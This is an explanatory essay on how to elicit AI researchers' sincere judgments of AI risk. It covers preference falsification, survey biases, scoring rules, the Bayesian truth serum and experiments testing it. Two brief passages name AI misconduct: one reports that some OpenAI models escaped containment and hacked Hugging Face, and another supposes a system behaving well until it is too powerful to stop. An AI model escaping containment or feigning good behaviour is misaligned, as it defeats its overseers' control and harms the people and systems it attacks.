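# Eliciting Sincere Judgments of AI Risk from Researchers with Careers and Reputations at Stake

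## Why researchers' public statements about AI risk may differ from their beliefs

Governments, journalists and companies ask AI researchers how dangerous the technology could become, and the answers are influential because few other people know the systems well. These researchers also have jobs, shares, grants and colleagues to consider, so some may express less worry in public than they feel, and others more. Economists, psychologists and survey statisticians have developed methods for getting closer to a person's *sincere judgment*, the answer she would give if no reward or penalty depended on it. These include anonymous surveys, indirect questions, payment formulas that favour honesty, forecasting panels and confidential reporting.

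The problem is older than AI. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one vehicle. For a main engine failure, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300 and management estimated 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, so the disagreement was not simply between candid engineers and evasive managers.

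Feynman had also taken a small poll, which he recalled in a lecture that Caltech printed the next year (Feynman, 1987). He had asked Marshall for a meeting with engineers and no managers, but managers came anyway. He handed out paper and asked four people to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines. Three engineers wrote, in different technical terms, about 1 in 200. The manager, Mr. Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he claimed 100 percent confidence, then "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000, a risk 500 times smaller than the engineers' figure. Writing the answers down kept people from adjusting to what the others said, but it did not protect them, because Feynman then showed Lovingood what the engineers had written.

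Feynman thought NASA's managers might have exaggerated their estimate of the Shuttle's reliability to keep the agency's funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they and their engineers barely communicated. He later combined these explanations, theorizing that leaders who had oversold the Shuttle to Congress preferred not to hear about its difficulties because ignorance let them be more "honest" when they asked for funds. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong, and he found a counterexample in the avionics group, where managers and engineers talked freely and kept to their safety criteria.

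### Incentives in both directions

Equity may push an AI researcher either to keep quiet about risk or to warn of it. Silence is the most obvious effect, since a frightening statement might hurt the company whose shares she holds. But some people suspect the opposite motive. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over fears for humanity's survival, two months before any of his shares vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He said that forfeiting them left him with nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes sense only if warnings about AI raise the valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Pay in general probably favours silence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists the wish to keep a high income among the reasons why employees censor themselves, and treats that self-censorship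 as a limit on what outside reviewers of an AI company can learn.

Loyalty to an employer can also make researchers' public statements differ from their beliefs, even when they own no shares in the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, retired from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after writing to colleagues that his team felt a tension between research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED report. His complaint concerned economic research, not catastrophe. OpenAI maintained that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to an excerpt reprinted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

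Researchers may also hold back because of how colleagues would react. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning researcher recalls being openly mocked for raising the risk of extinction and, by about 2016, having colleagues politely change the subject instead, as if humouring a cult member. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times in September 2026, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy wants more researchers to warn publicly about AI risk, so he is not a neutral source on why they had not done so.

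Other incentives, including money and attention, favour alarm. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes AI safety as a "one-donor field" until government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. A researcher who depends on a single donor worried about AI risk has a reason not to say publicly that the worry is overblown, although a count of grants cannot show whether anybody changed what they said to win one. Alarm can also attract audiences that reassuring papers do not get. By Mills's account, Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views within days.

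Group membership matters too, because a person whose friends, employers and reviewers all come from one circle has more to lose by dissenting. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions spread a shared set of ideas among people who work on AI safety. In announcing a talk on the same research, Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, described a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. These sources document the group, but they don't show that any particular member overstated her fears to stay in it.

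Finally, companies may profit from making their models sound dangerous, because frightening claims about a model also suggest that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing for its Mythos model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman sells a competing product, so his accusation warrants as much skepticism as the publicity he criticized.

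It is hard to say which set of pressures is stronger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. One Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to The Irish Times. These people had an employer and a reputation to lose and spoke under their own names, which counts against the view that insiders stay silent, but less against the view that they were waiting for somebody else to go first. The second view fits a group chat message quoted in the same report, in which an Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

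### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) is the standard account of why people wait for others to speak first. Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view other than one's own because of expected social or professional consequences. In his model, a person deciding what to say considers how her words will affect the outcome, how other people will react, and how uncomfortable she would feel misrepresenting herself. One voice among thousands hardly changes the outcome, so she mainly weighs her reputation against her self-respect. Speaking does less damage to her reputation as more people say the same thing, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will.

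Ten researchers might all privately share a worry but differ in how many others they need to hear before speaking. The first will speak regardless, the second needs to hear one other person, the third needs to hear two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second researcher also needed to hear two others, only the first would speak. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an outsider would think the whole group was worried in the first case and would see the only speaker as a crank in the second.

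The same arithmetic applies to ten private sceptics in a circle of worried colleagues. It also makes sudden changes in public statements hard to interpret. Leahy called the September 2026 outpouring "a bit of a dam break", which either thresholds or a real change of mind would produce. Researchers had been given a reason to change their minds in July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of those who joined in may also have claimed to be more worried than they were.

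*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. For example, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves were. Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, because people infer their colleagues' beliefs from what their colleagues say. It can also arise when everyone is sincere. If the twenty most confident people in a field of thousands do most of the talking, everyone else can misjudge what the field believes.

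In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The Center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Each expert would then know that the others were concerned, and that the others knew she was too. The list of signatures did show that concern was respectable, but it is a weak measure of expert opinion because it counts only people willing to sign in public and doesn't record how many read the statement and disagreed.

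### Four things inside one survey number

In a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Such a figure can reflect several problems at once, each needing a different remedy: insincere answers, a skewed set of respondents, mistaken ideas of what peers think, and guesses from people who have no settled belief.

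Giving an insincere answer on a questionnaire is a form of preference falsification. Survey researchers call the difference between true and reported answers *sensitivity bias* when it comes from fear of how others will react. A researcher who believes the risk is 10 percent may report 2 percent because her employer would dislike a high estimate, or 20 percent because her friends would dislike a low one.

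A survey can mislead even if every answer is honest, because the people who reply may differ in their views from those who do not. The resulting error is called *nonresponse bias*. AI Impacts asked about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, of whom about 1,390 put the risk at 5 percent or more. The true share among the 20,000 could be as low as 7 percent, if all the nonrespondents would have answered lower, or as high as 93 percent, if they all would have answered 5 percent or more. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies alone cannot rule them out. Scientific American found people who had different reasons for not taking part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face,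 generally ignores emails from strangers who want work from her. She guessed that junior people and people keen to be heard reply more often. Refusals like Dietterich's would raise the average risk estimate, while the effect of refusals like Mitchell's is unclear.

Researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their peers think can subtly affect the risk estimates they report. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to an estimate of 10 percent, but she wrongly thinks her colleagues would say 1 percent. She may insincerely report 3 percent to avoid looking foolish. Or she may sincerely settle on 3 percent because she thinks so many clever people probably know something she doesn't. In the second case, promising her confidentiality wouldn't change her answer, but accurate information about her colleagues' views might change it considerably.

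Finally, some survey respondents have no settled belief to hide. Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a survey led by Katja Grace and later regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She has a point, since even a vague worry among researchers is informative about the field. But a vague worry is different from a considered probability of 5 percent, and someone who makes up a figure on the spot may give another when the wording changes.

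### Anonymity, confidentiality and accuracy

The usual first remedy for insincerity is to separate people's answers from their identities. An answer is *anonymous* if nobody, including the organiser, can link it to the person who gave it, and *confidential* if the organiser can make the link but promises not to reveal it. People confuse the two in everyday speech. For example, four people described OpenAI's economic research to WIRED "on the condition of anonymity" (as reprinted by beSpacific), but reporters who know who their sources are are offering them confidentiality.

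The difference between anonymity and confidentiality matters most to a researcher who fears a leak, a subpoena or a change of management. Anonymity protects her against all three, unless her job title, employer and years of experience together identify her. But if she is anonymous, the organiser cannot easily check that she is an AI researcher, stop her from answering twice, or ask her what she meant. Confidentiality allows the organiser to do all of this, but she has to trust the organiser to protect her identity.

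Even with perfect anonymity, respondents still have an incentive to misstate their beliefs, because they know the organiser will publish the total and they may want to influence it. Somebody who wants regulation can write 50 percent, and somebody who dreads it can write zero, without risking anything. Some schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, therefore try to reward honest answers. Bayesian truth serum does this by scoring each answer against other people's answers.

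A sincere estimate can also be wrong. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two vehicles with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore close, and management's 1 in 100,000 was far too low, even if every manager sincerely believed it. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked against a record like this.

Incentives can also shape what researchers believe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, described this happening to him in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He recalled that he had understood the arguments about losing control of AI when he read them around 2019, but had gone on feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way". He had built a career and an identity on AI being useful, and he found it painful to think otherwise.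 He had also believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. An anonymous survey in 2019 would have recorded his earlier view, because he sincerely held it.

The methods below therefore address different problems. None of them alone corrects for a skewed set of respondents. The remedy for that is to draw a random sample and follow up with people who do not reply.

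| Method | How it works | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Nobody can link an answer to a person | Insincere answers |
| Indirect questioning | No single answer reveals the respondent's view | Insincere answers |
| Predicting peers' answers | Respondents guess what colleagues said, and organisers compare the guesses with the replies | Mistaken ideas of what peers think |
| Bayesian truth serum | Payment favours answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted | Insincere answers |
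| Forecasting panel | Participants study a question, exchange reasons and revise their probabilities | No settled belief |
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecasters earn more by predicting another group's median forecast | Insincere answers and no settled belief, where the outcome lies too far off to reward accuracy |
| Confidential reporting | A person tells a recipient who promises not to reveal her name | Insincere public statements, including reassuring ones |

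## How payment schemes reward honest answers that cannot be checked

Anonymity can remove a reason to lie, but it does not give a researcher a reason to think hard before she answers. Economists have tried to provide that reason with payment formulas that make a careful, honest answer the most profitable. This is easy when the truth comes out soon afterwards, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes, if the organiser later learns the outcome.

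The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a researcher believes that an event has a 10 percent chance and reports 10 percent, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Reporting 2 percent raises it to 0.0964, and reporting 30 percent raises it to 0.13. Any misstatement adds the square of the difference between what she believes and what she reports, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting honestly, but a small misstatement adds very little. At $10 a point, reporting 2 percent instead of 10 would cost her about six cents on average.

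The Brier score is of little use for forecasts of AI catastrophe, partly because the outcome may be decades away and few people will work hard today for a payment due in 2100. However, Lehmann (2025) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser only might score the forecast. For example, psychologists who predict the results of ten repeat experiments have reason to be honest about all ten even if only one is eventually run.

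That argument fails if the chance of payment depends on the outcome, as it does with extinction. Nobody collects a reward or pays a penalty after extinction, so a forecaster cares only about her score in the futures where people survive. In those futures the Brier penalty is the square of the risk she reported, and she minimises it by reporting zero, even if she privately believes the risk is 50 percent. Lehmann illustrates the same problem with an employee whose firm will pay her for an accurate forecast of its own bankruptcy.

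### Peer prediction

An organiser who cannot compare answers with the truth can compare them with each other. The simplest way is to pay people for agreeing, but this rewards them for guessing the majority view. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognises an animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx will label it "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. Likewise, a researcher who is worried about AI but thinks most of her colleagues are not would earn more by saying she is unworried.

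In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, final version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser found a better comparison, which they called *peer prediction*. Their example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 85 percent of the people who try it like it, and if it is bad, 45 percent do. A customer who dislikes the product should still think there is a 54 percent chance that the next customer will like it, because so many people like even bad products. If the organiser paid for agreement, she would therefore pretend to have liked it.

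Under peer prediction, the organiser uses a customer's answer about a product to forecast another customer's answer, and scores her on that forecast. Her score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the forecast gave to the other customer's actual answer. If she admits that she disliked the product, the organiser forecasts a 54 percent chance that the other customer liked it. If she pretends that she liked it, he forecasts 71 percent, which she knows is too high. Her expected score is -0.69 if she is honest and -0.75 if she lies, so she does better by being honest. She doesn't have to calculate any of this, but she has to trust the organiser to calculate it correctly.

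But the organiser needs to know the 50, 85 and 45 percent figures in advance, and the customers need to agree with them. Economists call such shared starting beliefs a *common prior*. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating the prior from past ratings, which is reasonable for a website with thousands of restaurant reviews. But there is no comparable record of researchers' opinions on earlier technologies that did and did not cause human extinction. Miller and colleagues also suggested asking people for their priors before they try the product, but AI researchers have already formed their opinions.

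Peer prediction can also go wrong when a person knows something about her peer's answer that does not come from her own opinion. Miller and colleagues cited an economic model of "yes men", employees who have their own view of a project and some idea of what the boss thinks. They concluded that no scoring formula can get such an employee to reveal only her own view. An AI researcher who eats lunch with her colleagues every day is in a similar position, because she may know whether they will call the risk small or large, regardless of her own view.

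### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way for the organiser to do without the prior. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. Her score under this scheme, the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), is:

Score = ln(A ÷ G) + α × Σ a × ln(p ÷ a)

A is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as she did, and G is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for that answer. (The geometric mean of 100 numbers is the hundredth root of their product.) The first term is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The second term measures the accuracy of her prediction. For each possible answer, a is its actual share and p is the share she predicted, and Σ means adding up the results for all the answers. This sum is zero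 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organiser can set the weight α to any positive number.

Suppose 100 researchers answer yes or no to whether AI has more than a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction this century. Forty say yes, and all 100 had predicted that 25 percent would. Each yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each no scores ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22. Because everyone made the same prediction, the accuracy term lowers every score by the same amount, about 0.05 if α is 1. At $10 a point, a researcher who said yes earns $6.93 more than one who said no.

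With α at 1, the gains and losses cancel. The 40 who said yes receive $4.16 each and the 60 who said no owe $2.77 each, although an organiser can pay everyone a flat fee so that nobody loses money. The researchers who said yes earn more because their view was unexpectedly common, regardless of how dangerous AI actually is.

A researcher has to answer before she knows how her colleagues will answer, so the scheme works only if she expects honesty to be profitable. Honesty looks profitable even to people who know they are in a minority, because each person's opinion is a small piece of evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that either 10 percent or 40 percent of the field is worried, with equal odds. A worried researcher should then consider 40 percent four times as likely as 10 percent, so she expects 34 percent of the field to be worried. An unworried colleague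 who reasons the same way expects only 22 percent to be worried.

The worried researcher thus expects most of her colleagues to underestimate how common her view is. In a large survey where the others are honest, her expected score on the first term is 0.17 if she says yes and -0.12 if she says no. Her unworried colleague expects 0.02 from an honest no and -0.33 from a false yes. Both expect to score better by telling the truth, even though both expect a large majority to answer "no". Paying for agreement would instead have led the worried researcher to lie.

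In the survey where all 100 researchers predicted 25 percent, the worried and the unworried made the same prediction, so they were not treating their own opinions as evidence of what their colleagues thought. Each of them would therefore have expected a score of zero on the first term from either answer. The $6.93 arose only because they had all mispredicted their colleagues' answers, so it could not have motivated any researcher to be honest unless she had foreseen that error.

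### When the assumptions fail

Prelec's proof assumes that respondents have a common prior, that there are many of them, and that the others are honest. A common prior means that two people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction about everyone else. But a worried researcher at an AI safety non-profit and one in a university robotics department would probably make different predictions. Lehmann points out that organisers could easily check this assumption by comparing respondents' predictions, but found no study that reported doing so. Published data from forecasting studies show that people often start from very different beliefs.

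Pluralistic ignorance can reverse the incentive, so that a researcher expects a false answer to score higher than an honest one. A worried researcher whose colleagues never mention catastrophe might think that only 10 percent of the field agrees with her, and that her colleagues will all guess 15 percent. She would then expect an honest yes to score ln(0.10/0.15) = -0.41 and a false no to score ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. She may be wrong about the field, but she will act on what she believes. A sceptic surrounded by worried colleagues could make the same mistake in the other direction. BTS is therefore least dependable in groups whose members have misled each other about their views, and these are the groups where an organiser would most like to use it.

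Published surveys cause a different problem. The scheme works because a respondent can infer something about other people's opinions from her own, but if she has just read a large survey of her field, she can infer very little more that way. AI researchers can already look up several such surveys.

### Versions for small groups and simpler payments

The number of respondents BTS needs depends on the prior, which the organiser does not know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a three-person example in which a respondent expects to score -0.45 by being honest and 0.30 by lying. With so few people, the shares the formula compares are very crude. This matters for AI because the people who know most about a particular model may be a team of eight.

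*Robust BTS* works with as few as three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer a yes-or-no question and predict how common "yes" will be. The organiser shifts Ben's prediction by its distance from 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer, moving it up if Ana says yes and down if she says no. If Ben predicts 34 percent, the adjusted figure is 68 percent for a yes and zero for a no. The organiser then treats this figure as Ana's forecast of Chloe's answer and scores it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Ana receives a separate score for the accuracy of her own prediction.

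Ana wants the adjusted figure to be as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew Ben's opinion as well as her own. Ben's prediction reflects only his opinion. If Ana privately thinks yes, adding her evidence to his makes a yes from Chloe more likely than Ben thought, so she wants the organiser to move the figure up. If she thinks no, she wants it to go down. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, a person who thinks yes expects to earn 0.79 by saying so and 0.66 by lying. The proof relies on the fact that expected loss under the Brier score depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true belief, which is not the case for the logarithmic score. Each person's total is between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money.

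Robust BTS still requires a common prior, and it handles only yes-or-no questions. Later work extends it to questions with several answers, but still doesn't handle probabilities well. The original BTS can score ranges such as "1 to 5 percent", but it treats them as unrelated labels, ignoring which ranges are adjacent. Lehmann found an energy survey in which experts who forecast a price rise of 26 to 50 percent would have received a negative score, while those who forecast a smaller or larger rise would have received high positive ones. An organiser could instead ask whether the risk of a major AI crisis exceeds 1 percent, then 2 percent, and so on, which Lehmann considers theoretically possible but exhausting in practice.

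*Choice-matching*, which Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019, pairs a question whose answer cannot be checked with one that can be checked soon. In Lehmann's example, the distant question is how much of the world's energy nuclear fusion will supply in 2100, and the near one is whether a company will reach a certain milestone by 2030. The organiser groups people by their answers to the distant question, then pays each person partly for their own accuracy on the near question and partly for their group's average accuracy.

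For AI, the distant question might be whether the risk of extinction exceeds 5 percent, and the near one whether a serious accident of a specified kind will occur next year. Suppose worried researchers put the chance of the accident at 60 percent and unworried ones put it at 20 percent. A worried researcher who believes the 60 percent figure expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 from the worried group's forecasts and 0.40 from the unworried group's. She wants her pay to depend on the group she expects to forecast better, so she answers the distant question truthfully to be grouped with them. This scheme is easier to explain than a ratio of logarithms, and the organiser can pay everybody within a year or so.

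However, choice-matching works only if respondents expect the two questions to divide people in the same way. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired residents' willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation. Only 54 percent of participants thought that people who would pay more for one would also give more to the other, and 25 percent thought the opposite. The same problem could easily arise with questions about AI. A researcher who expects many accidents next year may be less worried about a later catastrophe because she thinks the accidents will frighten governments into preventing anything worse. Another may expect no accidents but still be worried, because she thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was too powerful to stop. If respondents don't expect the worried and the unworried to answer the near question differently, choice-matching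 gives them no reason to be honest about the distant one.

### Equilibria in which everyone lies

Prelec's theorem is that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else tells the truth. But there are other equilibria. If every researcher gave the opposite of her real answer and predicted that the others would do the same, each would get the same score as if everyone had been honest. In another equilibrium, each researcher ignores what she believes, says yes with 5 percent probability, and predicts that 5 percent of the others will say yes. In a large survey, either answer then scores about zero, so a researcher gains nothing by being the only honest one.

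People can sometimes earn more by all giving the same false answer than by being honest. In the product example used by Miller and colleagues, honest customers score about -0.63 on average, but they score ln(0.71) = -0.34 if they all claim to like the product whatever they think of it. Miller and colleagues suggested drawing the scores from a fixed pot, so that customers cannot all gain at once, and choosing each person's peer at random after the answers are in. Witkowski and Parkes concede that multiple equilibria are unavoidable unless the organiser already has some answers he trusts, although one variant of robust BTS ensures that no other equilibrium pays more than the honest one. Lehmann reports that honesty is the equilibrium that pays most in some newer schemes, but these generally require each person to answer several questions.

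A shared habit that nobody arranged is a more realistic danger than hundreds of researchers plotting to win a few dollars each. If everybody in a company or circle knows which answer is acceptable, whether "yes" or "no", they can all give it and predict that their colleagues will too. Someone who honestly gives a different answer earns no bonus for it if her colleagues have correctly predicted how rare that answer will be.

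### Respondents with something else at stake

The theorems apply to people who care only about the payment. Lehmann's survey of the field explicitly assumes that respondents are indifferent to what the organiser does with their answers. AI researchers are rarely indifferent, because they may fear that their answers will leak, and many want to influence policy.

Suppose a researcher would lose $100,000 in pay and shares if she were exposed as having said yes. Even if she foresaw that yes would pay $6.93 more than no, the money alone would favour honesty only if the chance of exposure were below about 1 in 14,400. In the example where either 10 or 40 percent of the field is worried, her expected gain from honesty is only $2.97, so the chance would have to be below about 1 in 33,700. A sceptic whose friends and funders would drop her for saying no faces a similar calculation. Many people prefer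 to tell the truth even without payment, but then the payment isn't the reason they are honest.

The payment can also reveal the answer. In the example with 100 researchers, anyone who sees that a participant received $4.16 knows that she said yes. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, designed a version of peer prediction to prevent this. They add random noise to the published result and to the payments, so that no single answer has much effect on what outsiders can see. More noise makes the result less accurate but may persuade more people to take part. Ghosh and colleagues still assume that participants trust the organiser, that outsiders never see a given person's own payment, and that the organiser knows in advance how answers tend to be distributed. They also found that if there is no upper limit to how much people might value their privacy,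 no finite payment can persuade everyone to take part honestly.

Better privacy does not help with respondents who want to change policy. Suppose a researcher would pay $10,000 to see a certain law passed, and thinks a false answer will raise its chances by 1 in 1,000. The false answer is worth $10 to her, more than the $6.93 she might lose.

Miller and colleagues propose to overcome conflicts of interest by raising the payments until they outweigh the other motive. In theory, this works for any conflict of known size. If exposure has a 1 percent chance of costing a researcher $100,000, she expects to lose $1,000 by being honest, and the organiser must pay more than $1,400 a point to offset this. Under the version of BTS in which gains and losses cancel, the researchers who said no would then owe about $400 each. The theorems assume that people are indifferent to risk, but most people dislike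 gambles of that size. The organiser also has to guess how large the conflict is, because people with something to hide will not tell him.

### Pricing insurance against AI catastrophes

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed using BTS where a lot of money would depend on the answers. He argued that neither an AI company nor a private insurer could pay for a catastrophe the company caused, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make AI companies careful. He suggested that the government insure them instead. Any company that trains a model above a certain size would have to join the programme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

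To set the fees, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would be surveyed on how likely they are. Some of these experts would work at the insured companies and know things about their models that the government does not. They would typically estimate the chance of a particular disaster within a given period for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. The survey would run every year or so, and a company that had skipped the last one could not train a new model. Trout argues that companies could reveal what their private knowledge implies about risk without revealing the knowledge itself. Under Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), experts would be paid at once, so they would not have to collect a reward after a catastrophe.

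Trout recognised that a company would want to understate the risk to lower its fee. One of his remedies is to greatly increase the BTS payments. Suppose that answering "low" instead of "high" would save a company $1 million. With the same gap as in the example of the 100 researchers, the government would have to pay about $1.4 million a point to cancel this out. If it paid every expert at that rate, those who gave the less profitable answer would owe about $400,000 each, so the government would need to cover their losses or reserve the high rate for companies. A company that admits its next model is dangerous may also face stricter laws and nervous investors, and the government cannot easily calculate a payment to offset those.

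Trout's other remedy is to ignore a company's own risk estimate when calculating that company's fee. This removes the incentive to understate the risk, but the estimate would still count toward its competitors' fees. Trout welcomes this because it gives each company a reason to refuse if the industry tries to agree on low estimates. But a company that gains when its rivals pay more would want to report a higher risk than it believes.

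Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts with no conflicts of interest, so that everyone could expect the majority to be honest. Such experts may be hard to find in a field where so many people depend on AI companies or on donors who worry about AI. The programme would create a new conflict, because Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research projects proposed by companies and their partner research institutions. Safety researchers who answer the survey might then benefit from a higher estimate of risk. A large majority of outsiders would also dilute the inside knowledge that was the reason for surveying the companies.

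Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. These might deter a secret agreement among companies, but there is nobody to fine when experts share a sense of which answer is respectable. He also warns that BTS breaks down if respondents base their predictions on a recent survey, and would forbid participants to run their own surveys shortly before the official one. But the official survey could cause the same problem, because the fees would show everyone roughly what the experts had said the year before, and respondents could base their predictions on that.

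Trout was confident in the theory and called for more tests of whether BTS works in practice. A year later, Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and concluded that he could not yet recommend any for use in science, policy or business. The evidence for them was sparse and weak, and most were too complicated for respondents to understand how their answers affected their pay. A trial that paid independent experts small sums and set no fees would avoid several of the problems with Trout's programme, but would also exclude most people with inside knowledge of AI companies.

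## Experiments on truth serums

To test whether a truth serum works, an experimenter needs questions whose honest answers he already knows. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave 133 people at two universities a list of 72 names and terms from subjects such as history, philosophy and computing, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the share of these that people claimed to recognise measured dishonesty, carelessness or both.

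Weaver and Prelec offered some participants $25 if their score under the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) was in the top third, and gave the others a one-in-three chance of $25 in a lottery. To tempt people to lie, they also offered some participants in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The lottery group claimed to know 20 percent of the invented items without the 10-cent offer and 42 percent with it. The BTS group claimed to know 14 percent in both cases. BTS participants recognised about as many real items as the untempted lottery group, so they weren't just saying no to everything. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests that some of the improvement came from taking more care.

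Weaver and Prelec then repeated the experiment online with 117 students, a 25-cent temptation, and a screen after each item showing what each answer paid. Tempted students claimed to know 55 percent of the invented items without BTS and 16 percent with it. In another experiment, tempted participants who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52 percent of the invented items, compared with 21 percent for tempted participants under BTS.

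Some people still claimed to recognise invented items, probably sincerely. In the online experiment, 54 percent of the untempted BTS group claimed to recognise "interjunction", a fake term that resembles "interjection", and 43 percent claimed to recognise a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. Paying for honesty does not correct sincere mistakes, and a survey about AI risk has no invented items to reveal them.

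### Votes on donations

People tend to exaggerate their generosity when no money is at stake, which gives experimenters another way to check for honesty. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency. In favour were 44 percent of voters when the vote was binding and 76 percent when it was hypothetical. When the vote was hypothetical but participants were paid according to their BTS scores, 47 percent voted in favour, close to the binding result. However, the experiment had only 114 participants across four groups, so a single vote could change a group's result by three or four percentage points.

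Barrage and Lee had run a similar experiment with students in 2010 and got a weaker result. According to Lehmann, 40 percent voted to donate when the money was real, 81 percent when the vote was hypothetical, and 66 percent when it was hypothetical with BTS. BTS removed 15 points of a 41-point exaggeration, compared with 29 points out of 32 in Weaver and Prelec's experiment. Weaver and Prelec suggested that different instructions might explain the gap. Barrage and Lee also found that telling students about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well as BTS, and that BTS made only women and inexperienced participants more honest. Lehmann infers that BTS may not work well on panels of experienced men, a group that includes many AI researchers, though a subgroup result from one student experiment is weak evidence.

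### Telling people that honesty pays

Participants in most of these experiments never saw the BTS formula. Weaver and Prelec told them that a professor at MIT had recently invented a scoring method, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that people who told the truth would score higher overall. This announcement may have made the participants more honest, in which case the formula was irrelevant. An experimenter could make the same announcement and pay participants at random, and the participants couldn't tell.

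Lehmann calls the announcement without the explanation the "intimidation method". He compares it to an old technique in psychology in which researchers pretend to attach people to a lie detector. He found that it generally makes answers more accurate. In one study, laypeople judged the quality of online content better when promised a reward for honesty than when paid for accuracy. But he warns that the promise may be false, because under BTS honesty pays best only if everybody else is honest and several other assumptions hold. Respondents who discover this might stop believing researchers' instructions.

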